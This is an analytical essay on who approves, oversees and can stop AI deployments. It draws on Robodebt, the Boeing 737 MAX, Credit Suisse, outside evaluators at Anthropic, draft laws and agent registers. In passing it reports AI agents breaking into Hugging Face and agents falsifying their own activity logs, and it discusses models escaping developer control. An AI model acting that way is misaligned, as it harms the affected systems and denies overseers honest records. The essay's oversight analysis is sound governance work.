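Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. They defer to the algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice, and seldom improve the combined result. Green argues that oversight rules do harm because they make it easier to justify a flawed algorithm and shift responsibility from the officials who adopted it to the front-line staff who use it.

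Routine sign-off makes this worse. Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on a European Commission forum, gives the hypothetical example of a radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift. Over eight hours, that leaves about 29 seconds for each reading. The signature makes the radiologist legally liable even if there was no time to check the reading properly.

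The post goes too far in treating human review as hopeless. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites research on over 32,000 scans, in which radiologists overruled an AI tool about 2% of the time. Nearly 90% of those decisions to overrule it were correct. This shows that experts with enough time and skill can catch serious errors, but the figures cover only disagreements, so they do not measure how often radiologists accepted a wrong result.

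Elish and Green mostly write about people who work alongside a system, such as drivers and caseworkers. Someone who approves a deployment is in a better position, since the chief medical officer can spend weeks on one decision about NoteAssist and delay the launch for another test. Naming that officer could protect clinicians, because after a missed follow-up the hospital would also have to ask who decided that busy doctors could catch every omission.

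A named approver can still be blamed for a decision that other people made. This could happen if the hospital's board has already signed the contract, the officer receives a two-page summary the day before launch, and nobody has ever refused a system. Defenders of named approval reply that the approver must also have authority, time and information. To let a reader check this, the file should show whether the officer could refuse without someone else's permission, how long they had the evidence, and whether it included objections. If the officer lacked authority, time or information, the board should answer for the approval as well.

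Green doubts that a person's presence is enough, and proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review. The agency could still name an approver, who would then have a specific claim to verify, for example that clinicians reading drafts at their normal speed notice nine in ten planted omissions.

### Robodebt

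Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation, not AI, but a Royal Commission has documented in unusual detail how officials approved and defended it. To identify benefit overpayments, the scheme spread each recipient's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost their job and claimed benefits from January, correctly reporting no income. The scheme averaged their earnings over the whole year, which came to A$1,000 a fortnight, and so treated their reports as false. If they could not prove otherwise, often years later, the government demanded money back. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

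Officials had warnings from the beginning:

| When | Warning | Who had it | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Officials there and at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme | They left it out of the paper for Cabinet |
| 2014 | Two Human Services officials worried that nobody had tested the idea with policy, legal or outside experts | Human Services | The proposal went ahead under time pressure |
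| From 2017 | Members of an appeals tribunal rejected debts based on averaging | Human Services | Officials disregarded the tribunal's views |
| 2018 | A law firm, Clayton Utz, drafted advice on the scheme | Social Services lawyers | They paid for the draft but never had it finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful | The government | It stopped the scheme soon afterwards |

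Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, identifies the two worried officials, one of whom felt the time pressure himself. The head of Social Services said she did not learn of the draft advice until November 2019, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. The Royal Commission found no record of how anyone had decided to pay for the unfinished advice. A former department head testified that ministers' expectations had discouraged clear written briefs on sensitive matters.

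The scheme had a named approver of sorts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records that the social services minister, Scott Morrison, authorised officials to develop the proposal on 20 February 2015. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as part of the budget. The scheme was in one of 51 proposals from Morrison's portfolio, and the Cabinet paper mentioned neither averaging nor the legal advice.

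But the document Morrison signed in February included a warning that the plan would need a change in the law. The March paper omitted that warning, and the Royal Commission found that he had failed to ask why. Morrison rejected that finding, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that he had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

So naming an approver was not enough to prevent Robodebt, though a stricter rule might have been. If the approver had needed to attach the 2014 advice and answer it in writing, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, someone would have had to explain why the scheme was lawful without new legislation. Officials might have found that harder than leaving the advice out. The February approval covered only further development, so requiring a separate signature before the scheme went live would have given another chance to ask whether it was lawful.

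Early 2017 was probably the best chance to stop the Robodebt scheme. Human Services had paused it after a public outcry, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was looking into it. According to the Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Royal Commission found that the scheme's probable illegality was apparent by then. A rule requiring a fresh approval before restarting it would have forced somebody to sign with the complaints and legal doubts in front of them.

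Deliberate deception would have been harder to overcome. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers during preparation of the 2015 proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. An approver can respond to advice that colleagues conceal only if lawyers and other critics can send their objections directly to the approver.

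The two officials were blamed late, and the consequences were limited. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's findings came in March 2026, eleven years after the Cabinet decision. It referred neither official for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence, and it found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

### What would settle it

Researchers could compare how often decisions change after a challenge, before and after an organisation starts naming approvers. Suppose a group of hospitals changed 10 of 200 proposed AI deployments in the year before it named approvers and 20 of 200 in the year after. Chance alone could just about produce a difference of this size. The increase could also reflect better record-keeping, if doctors used to raise objections in the corridor and now put them in writing.

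The hospitals could solve the second problem by recording challenges for a year before they name anyone. Half could then introduce named approvers six months before the rest, so researchers could separate the rule's effect from a general rise in concern about AI. The hospitals should also count refusals, delays and harm to patients, in case approvers become too cautious.

An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could give experienced managers a realistic deployment file with a planted defect, such as test notes that contain almost no abnormal scans. They would tell some managers, chosen at random, that they will sign alone and must explain the decision to an informed reviewer, and tell the others that a committee will approve it. Varying the time and authority each group has would show how much naming an approver matters by itself.

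US agencies' public inventories did not count challenges or changed decisions before or after the April 2026 deadline, so the agencies missed a good opportunity to test whether naming an approver changes what people do. British regulators still have time to collect such figures before certification ends. If firms catch as many problems without the certificates, the signatures probably added little. Sceptics of naming an approver for AI deployments would have a strong case if named approvers found no more planted defects than committees did but took more of the blame when a deployment failed.

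## Who outside the organisation must be able to check and stop a deployment?

The Robodebt scheme ran for more than two years after the appeals tribunal's first rulings against it. The tribunal could cancel one person's debt and the Ombudsman could recommend changes, but neither could stop the scheme.

A complete internal record would have helped the Royal Commission assign responsibility afterwards. Whether it could have ended the scheme sooner depends on who would have read it and what they could have done. An outsider could be given the power to examine the evidence for a deployment, publish a view of it, delay the decision, or stop the system. Some frontier AI companies now let outsiders examine the evidence and publish their views, but there is dispute about whether anyone outside also needs the power to delay or stop a deployment.

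### A supervisor who could halt a launch

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a team of supervisors inside every frontier laboratory, with the same access as employees. Their model is bank supervision, which they say succeeds because the bank cannot cut off the supervisor's pay, the supervisor can escalate in steps from a question to an order, and the top step is an action, such as freezing a product.

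The participating laboratories would pay into a shared fund, and an independent body would run it. A supervisor with a concern would take it to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. One person, who does not report to the chief executive and whom the laboratory cannot dismiss, could halt three kinds of action:

- starting a training run that uses more than a stated amount of computing power
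- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting AI agents work outside a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing.

An emergency stop would last only a short time unless the independent body extended it, and the laboratory could appeal quickly. Supervisors would also have to record their decisions not to act, so that a reviewer could later find warnings they had not acted on.

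The paper proposes starting with a contract and adding a law later. It cites the New York clearing house, an association of banks that, before the United States had a central bank, examined its members when rumours spread and expelled those that failed. The paper acknowledges that a laboratory facing a costly stop could withdraw from such a contract or move the work abroad. A stop that bound only the first laboratory to sign would also help its rivals, so the stops would take effect once a set number had signed.

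The independent body is the least settled part of the plan. As the highest level of escalation, it would have to rule on urgent stops. But the paper outlines a body of five to seven members who judge companies' published answers and update their judgements every six months. They do not evaluate models and cannot stop anything. Supervisors would probably need a different body that could meet within hours and understand technical evidence.

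### Anthropic lets evaluators in

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) committed his company, Anthropic, to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report need not be complete.

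A team of evaluators from METR started work with Anthropic in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the team's work and said that it would publish its results and that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had supplied six METR employees with equipment and office space but could require them to redact some sensitive findings.

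METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check METR's reasoning.

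METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Outsiders were unlikely to learn this from Anthropic's own report. However, the review appeared in November, nearly four months after the date it examined, and METR had no power to stop a deployment in the meantime.

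Critics doubt that METR is independent enough even to inspect and publish its findings. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. More evaluators from more organisations would reduce the problem of personal ties. A company's power to revoke an evaluator's authority is harder to address without a law or a binding contract, because an evaluator who expects to lose access may soften a criticism before anyone threatens to withdraw it.

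A voluntary accord signed at the White House in late September doesn't change this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

### Proposals for an American law

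Amodei had already asked for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, The Decoder's article about an essay he published in June.

A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it to the Commerce Department. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account.

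This threshold would exclude many incidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as Amodei himself noted, so to meet it officials would have had to argue that a far worse attack was imminent. The 72 hours also start only when the assessment ends, so a slow evaluator could find a serious risk in the first week and report it in the eighth.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a broader law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait is useful because it would give evaluators time without first requiring them to prove that something was wrong. If they found a problem during the wait, though, they would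 still need the government to act on it.

A delay can also weaken an outside check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed US framework in which CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore lose its chance to object when companies were releasing the most models.

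### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission already has stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine providers that refuse up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

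The Commission does not approve models before release, so it can usually stop one only after people have started using it. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is doubtful that these powers cover a training run or agents in an internal test. The powers also apply only to models, so the Commission could act against the company whose model NoteAssist uses, but not against the hospital's decision to put NoteAssist on its wards.

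| Outsider | Status | Look | Publish | Delay | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | Proposal | Yes, like an employee | Yes, including any override | Yes, by a short emergency stop | Yes, for three kinds of action |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Voluntary, since October 2026 | Yes, like an employee | Yes, after redactions | No | No |
| Amodei's November outline | Proposal for a law | Yes | Probably, as METR does now | Yes, by a fixed wait | The government could block risky training |
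| European Commission | Law, since August 2026 | Yes, on demand | Partly, because it must protect trade secrets | Only once a model is on the market | Yes, within the EU |

### Boeing's checkers worked for Boeing

In June, Amodei chose as his model the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. The FAA's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX is a hard test of the idea.

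The MAX was a new version of an old aircraft. Its engines were larger and placed further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down when a sensor showed too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS force the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots of two aircraft lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

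The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, but it left much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing paid and supervised them. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, documented what the FAA missed as a result. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the outcome as "catastrophic". Some of the authorised employees knew about this test, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. In 2016, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Officials agreed without knowing that Boeing had made the software more powerful. In an internal survey that year, 39% of the authorised employees who replied reported undue pressure.

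NASA applies a stricter standard to software that could kill astronauts. Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that the people who check it have their own technical team, managers and budget. Boeing's checkers had the expertise but not their own managers or budget. METR has its own managers but depends on Anthropic for access. Anthropic's draft bill would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but a laboratory could still choose a gentler evaluator the following year.

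A lack of independence was only part of the FAA's failure. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, and the agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on one. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. Passengers were safer because more than one regulator could ground the plane, which is an argument against letting only one national agency stop an AI model.

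Congress kept the delegation system because the FAA could not easily replace all of Boeing's engineers. A law passed in December 2020 requires the agency to approve the individual employees who check on its behalf.

### Credit Suisse and the step FINMA never took

Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023 even though its supervisor, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), was outside the bank and had broad legal powers.

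FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had plenty of warning that Credit Suisse was in trouble. The bank lost more than $5 billion in 2021 when Archegos, an investment firm, failed. Customers moved about 110 billion francs out of the bank in the last three months of 2022. When confidence broke down again in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged its takeover by its rival UBS over a weekend.

In *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis*, FINMA (2023) reports that it conducted 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022. The reviews produced 382 points that required action, 113 of which FINMA rated as high or critical risks. Despite these reviews and eleven enforcement proceedings completed since 2012, the bank's leaders did not fix the problems.

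Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude from this that a supervisor must use its powers as well as hold them. They are right, but FINMA's strongest sanction may have been close to unusable, because withdrawing the licence of a bank that size could have set off the panic that FINMA wanted to prevent. FINMA also lacked some useful lesser powers, and afterwards it asked for the power to fine banks and for a senior managers regime like Britain's. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry criticised FINMA for having eased the bank's capital requirements in 2017.

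An AI regulator could face the same problem. If every hospital in a country relied on NoteAssist, an official who could only ban it would hesitate, because doctors might have no immediate replacement. The official would be more likely to act early if the law also allowed smaller steps, such as barring NoteAssist from new wards or requiring a weekly sample of drafts. Deadlines would help too. If the law had required FINMA to restrict the bank's new business once a critical finding had stayed open for a year, FINMA would have had to justify leaving the bank alone.

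### The case against an outside stop

Company staff know their systems better than any outsider does. They built the tests and can tell a real warning from a fault in the equipment. An outside supervisor who misreads a result could halt a safe model and harm the patients or customers who rely on it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not yet make standard claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine the people in charge of it. Giving outsiders access does not solve this problem. A bank supervisor can compare the bank's capital with a legal minimum, but an AI supervisor would often have to rely on judgement, and two competent supervisors might disagree. The lack of standards is a good reason to publish more of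 the evidence so that others can develop them, but a weaker reason to leave the decision to the company, whose staff also rely on judgement and have a product to sell.

Disclosure creates security risks. An attacker or a lobbyist can use a list of who can stop a model to choose whom to target, and the reasons for a decision may describe an unfixed weakness. Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit the risk by showing the full record only to the supervisor, but each outsider with an employee's access has an account that someone could steal.

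Supervisors can also come to share the views of the companies they oversee, especially because people with the right skills have often worked for such a company or hope to. The proposal includes a waiting period before anyone can move between the supervisor's team and the laboratory's payroll, but it says that no rule is likely to make supervisors completely independent.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was trying to shape the rules in its own favour. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can more easily afford the fixed costs of oversight than small ones, and Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws. But a rule can benefit the company that proposed it and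 still protect the public. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by having people outside the industry set the thresholds and by exempting developers whose models fall well below them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An outsider with full access still needs employees who will explain what the files mean and point to the ones that matter. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR's outside review.

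OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details.

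The three researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him in person, not in writing, that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. He said, "Talking to METR was my job." Jasmine Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Mikita Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press and said they feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or limiting its access.

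The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish a personnel file. But its remaining staff cannot see the file either, so anyone who works with an outside evaluator has to guess what is safe to say. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by listing in writing what its liaison staff may share. It could also let someone outside management read the evidence before it dismisses any of them. The board's safety committee could do this, though an outsider whom OpenAI does not appoint would be more convincing.

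### Comparing outsiders with insiders

METR's review of how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents found gaps, so outsiders can add something. It is less clear how much they add to a well-run internal review, and whether they need the power to stop a deployment for their review to have an effect.

Companies could measure what an outside check adds to an internal one. Before each launch, an internal team and an outside team would study the same evidence separately and give their recommendations to a third party, so that neither team could change its recommendation later. After twenty launches, reviewers would count the serious problems that only one team had found and the false alarms each had raised. The largest laboratories release too few models to give a quick answer, but a group of hospitals could reach twenty launches within a year.

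To test whether outsiders need the power to stop a launch, the hospitals could let a randomly chosen half of their outside reviewers delay a launch by thirty days, while the other half could only publish their findings. The power to delay would be hard to justify if hospitals fixed as many of the problems reported by reviewers who could only publish. The case for it would be much stronger if hospitals often launched despite those reports and fixed the problems later or never. Each hospital should also let an outsider order an unannounced shutdown once a year and time how long it takes, because a stop that is supposed to take two days might take two weeks.

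## How long does an approval last when systems change and agents keep acting?

An outside reviewer who approves a launch has examined one version of a system at one point in time. The vendor could replace that version the following week, and an AI agent may take thousands of actions a day that the reviewer never sees. The original approval may not cover the new version or the agent's later actions.

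### The approval stays the same while the use changes

Erpenbach argued in *Board Oversight of AI* (July 2026) that a system can keep its approval, its documents and its place on the risk register while its role in the organisation changes. The provider may push an update, someone may connect a new data source, or staff may come to depend on the output more than anyone planned. A company might adopt a model to summarise documents and later use it to rank or screen them, which carries different legal risks. The output of a tool meant to support a decision can also become the decision, because the person signing off does so as a formality.

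This last kind of drift can happen without any change to the software. Suppose the chief medical officer approved NoteAssist because clinicians would check every draft. In February they spent two minutes on each one, but by October they spend ten seconds. The version, the prompt and the wards are the same, so the system log shows nothing unusual, but the reason for the approval no longer holds.

Erpenbach wants boards to add a "functional continuity review" to check periodically whether the system still shapes the same decision and carries the same risk as when they approved it. Provider updates and new integrations could also prompt boards to reconsider the approval. The proposal is sensible, but Erpenbach gives no data on how often systems drift and doesn't specify how often boards should check.

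An approver could make such a review much easier by listing the facts the approval depends on, with a way to measure each. For NoteAssist, one such fact would be how long clinicians spend on a draft. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, similarly recommends tracking how quickly people respond to an agent's requests and how often they reject or modify its actions. Few rejections can mean people have stopped checking or that the agent is usually right, so the hospital would also need to find out what clinicians had missed.

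### Which changes need a new approval

OMB defines a significant modification as an update to an AI application, or to the context in which people use it, that meaningfully alters the application's impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. An agency must explain in its impact assessment how it will reassess the system after such a change, and it must design its monitoring to detect changes in the system or its context. But each agency writes its own reassessment rules, and OMB does not expressly require anyone to sign the risk acceptance again.

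Before launch, a high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system modified in this way needs a new conformity assessment. A hospital that makes such a modification itself can take on the legal duties of a provider.

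The table applies both definitions to three changes to NoteAssist, on the assumption that both sets of rules cover it.

| Change | Significant modification (US)? | Substantial modification (EU)? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces version 2.1 with version 2.2 | Yes, if the old test results no longer describe how the system performs | Yes, if the vendor had not planned the update and it affects compliance, for example by making drafts less accurate |
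| A hospital employee edits the prompt to halve the length of drafts | Yes, if the shorter drafts omit follow-ups that clinicians have learned to expect | Yes, if nobody had planned the edit and it makes drafts too inaccurate to comply |
| An engineer adds a tool that lets NoteAssist book appointments | Almost certainly, because the documentation describes a system that only drafts | Very likely, unless the vendor had planned it, because the purpose now includes acting for patients |

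Only the new tool is easy to classify in advance. The hospital has to run some tests on the new version and the edited prompt before it can tell whether either change was significant, so it cannot use either definition to decide whether to test.

The EU definition encourages providers to plan ahead, but one that describes future changes broadly in its first assessment may never need a second. An online guide from Sysart already advises companies to treat routine retraining within set limits as pre-approved, along with prompt adjustments that leave the intended purpose unchanged. The edit that made the bank's mortgage assistant recommend one product instead of listing several might well have qualified. Official guidelines may narrow this loophole. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines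 on substantial modification.

The two definitions also differ on drift. The EU's covers changes to the system, so it doesn't cover clinicians who stop reading the drafts. OMB's includes the context of use, but the word "update" suggests that somebody must have changed something, so it may not cover a decline in reading that nobody decided on.

IMDA would sort changes by risk. Minor ones, such as prompt refinements, may get a lighter review, while a model update or a change in the agent's autonomy may need a full one. This saves effort, but the mortgage assistant shows that a change that would count as minor can have a large effect. It is safer to run the same tests after every change and base the level of review on the results.

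### An approval that survives weekly updates

An approver can also approve future versions in advance. The chief medical officer might approve any version of NoteAssist that passes a fixed test, as long as its purpose, users and tools stay the same. Software could run the test every week and block any version that failed.

Weekly testing gives bad versions many chances to pass by luck, so the pass mark needs to be set carefully. Suppose each new version drafts summaries from 300 fresh notes with abnormal results and passes if it omits no more than six follow-ups (2%). A version with a true omission rate of 3% would omit nine on average but still pass about one time in five. An engineer who tried three such versions would have a roughly even chance of getting at least one through.

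Allowing only two omissions would cut the chance that a version omitting 3% passes to less than 1%, but a good version, which omits only 0.5%, would fail about one time in five. Whichever limit is used, the record should include the failed attempts, since a pass on the fourth try is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

### A register for agents that keep running

An agent can stay in use, unchanged, after the reason for its approval no longer applies. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an agent as an instruction that keeps running after the person who gave it has moved on. The agent stores the instruction but not its purpose. They want every organisation to keep a register that gives each agent an owner, a purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. Something other than the agent would record its actions in the register.

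Suppose a hospital has an agent that looks every night for abnormal results with no follow-up booked. Its entry might contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of outpatient care, by name |
| Purpose, in one line by the owner | Remind clinicians about abnormal results that have no follow-up appointment |
| Permissions | Read test results and appointments, and send messages to clinicians |
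| Expiry | 30 June, unless the owner renews it |
| Activity record | Written by the hospital's records and messaging systems |

If the hospital moves its bookings to new software in April, the agent may start sending reminders about patients who already have appointments. A new head of department who reads the one-line purpose can see that the agent no longer serves it. The last field matters because agents have falsified their own activity logs, as in the OpenAI incident.

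IMDA recommends a similar central catalogue that gives every agent its own verifiable identity. It also advises against letting people give an agent more access than they have themselves. But it would let an organisation tie an agent to a department, or even to a supervising agent, instead of a person. If the reminders went wrong, the board would then have to find out who in the department was supposed to be watching the agent.

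Nobody has good figures on how many agents run without approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations reported finding unapproved agents, while only about a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old agents. They warn that the survey was run for a vendor of control tools and its results are rough. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) puts the ratio of machine identities to human ones in companies at more than 80 to 1, but machine identities include every account or access key that software uses, and most of these may have nothing to do with AI.

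The ratio still helps show what a register can cover. An organisation with 1,000 employees would have about 80,000 machine identities. Renewing each of them twice a year would take 640 decisions every working day, and nobody would read them. The register should therefore list agents, not every key they use. The keys can expire automatically. Kurtz and Krawiecka favour granting access for a single task and revoking it when the task ends.

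An expiry date can also do harm. If the reminder agent stops on 30 June because its owner is on leave, some patients may miss a follow-up. The hospital could warn the owner a month ahead and name a deputy who can renew the approval. Renewals could easily become a formality, as annual certificates did for some British financial firms, so the owner should at least see what the agent has done since the last renewal.

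### Time to build and time to check

Each new version needs a review, which may take longer than the developer takes to produce the next version. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI laboratories publish two numbers for each new generation of models. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose content was fixed in advance. The review covers the model's new abilities, the tasks for which people should stop relying on it, and any behaviour that nobody can yet explain.

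They deliberately avoid calling the second number "time to understand", because a review can end even when understanding is incomplete. They are concerned about "review debt", which builds up when a laboratory trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the important problems and uncertainties in the last one, but they don't think checking must always be quicker than building.

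Suppose a laboratory releases a new version every six weeks, and one team needs ten weeks to review each.

| Version | Released in week | Review ends in week | Newest version by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 30 | 6 |
| 4 | 18 | 40 | 7 |
| 5 | 24 | 50 | 9 |

After a year, the laboratory has released nine versions and the team has reviewed five. Its report on version 5 arrives 26 weeks after that version's release, when most users have probably moved on. The number of unreviewed versions, four, is only a rough measure of the debt, because those versions might contain no serious problems or several.

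Hiring a second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still end four weeks after the next version came out. The laboratory could also ask for a full review of every third version and a four-week review of the changes in the other two. Three reviews would then take 18 weeks, the same as three release cycles, so a single delay would start a new backlog. Reviewing only the changes could also miss a problem that builds up over several versions.

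The remaining option is to wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish in advance what must be complete before it takes each major step. If the rule required a finished review before every release, this laboratory would put out six versions a year instead of nine. A fixed delay might not be enough, since the 60-day minimum in Amodei's November outline would end ten days before a ten-week review. At first, they ask laboratories only to publish their rule, and leave binding consequences to the contract Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for later.

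Laboratories could manipulate both numbers, for example by starting the building clock late or defining the review so narrowly that it is bound to finish on time. The paper therefore proposes that the outside supervisor keep the clocks. Until there is one, laboratories would keep their own clocks and publish their definitions. Even when reported honestly, the numbers don't measure safety, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality.

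### How many approvals can one person give?

An agent can act too often for anyone to review everything it does. An organisation can require a person to approve each action, only actions above a certain level of risk, or whole classes of action in advance. Existing products differ even in what they count as one decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of such designs, finds that some products require approval for every use of a tool, some for a whole plan, and some once for an entire session.

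IMDA's guidance includes a case study of Dayos, a Singapore software company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

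Suppose an organisation with the same mix receives 500 requests a day, each needing one action, and has one reviewer with seven hours to spend on them. The agent may handle 450. Under the class approach, assume the head of IT has pre-approved all 300 low-risk actions and the 100 most standard of the 150 riskier ones. The reviewer approves the other 50 individually and checks a sample of 20 pre-approved actions afterwards.

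| Method | Items for the reviewer each day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 450 approvals | 56 seconds |
| Approve actions above a risk threshold | 150 approvals | 2 minutes 48 seconds |
| Approve classes in advance | 50 approvals and 20 later checks | 6 minutes |

If every request required ten tool calls and the reviewer had to approve each call, they would have 4,500 approvals a day and less than six seconds for each.

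More approvals can make a system less safe if they wear the reviewer out. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. After that, reliability falls two percentage points with each further review, down to 20%. With a capacity of 50 reviews, 39% of dangerous actions got through when the software sent everything to the reviewer, and 22% when it sent only the riskiest 72%. This result depends on the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not measure in people.

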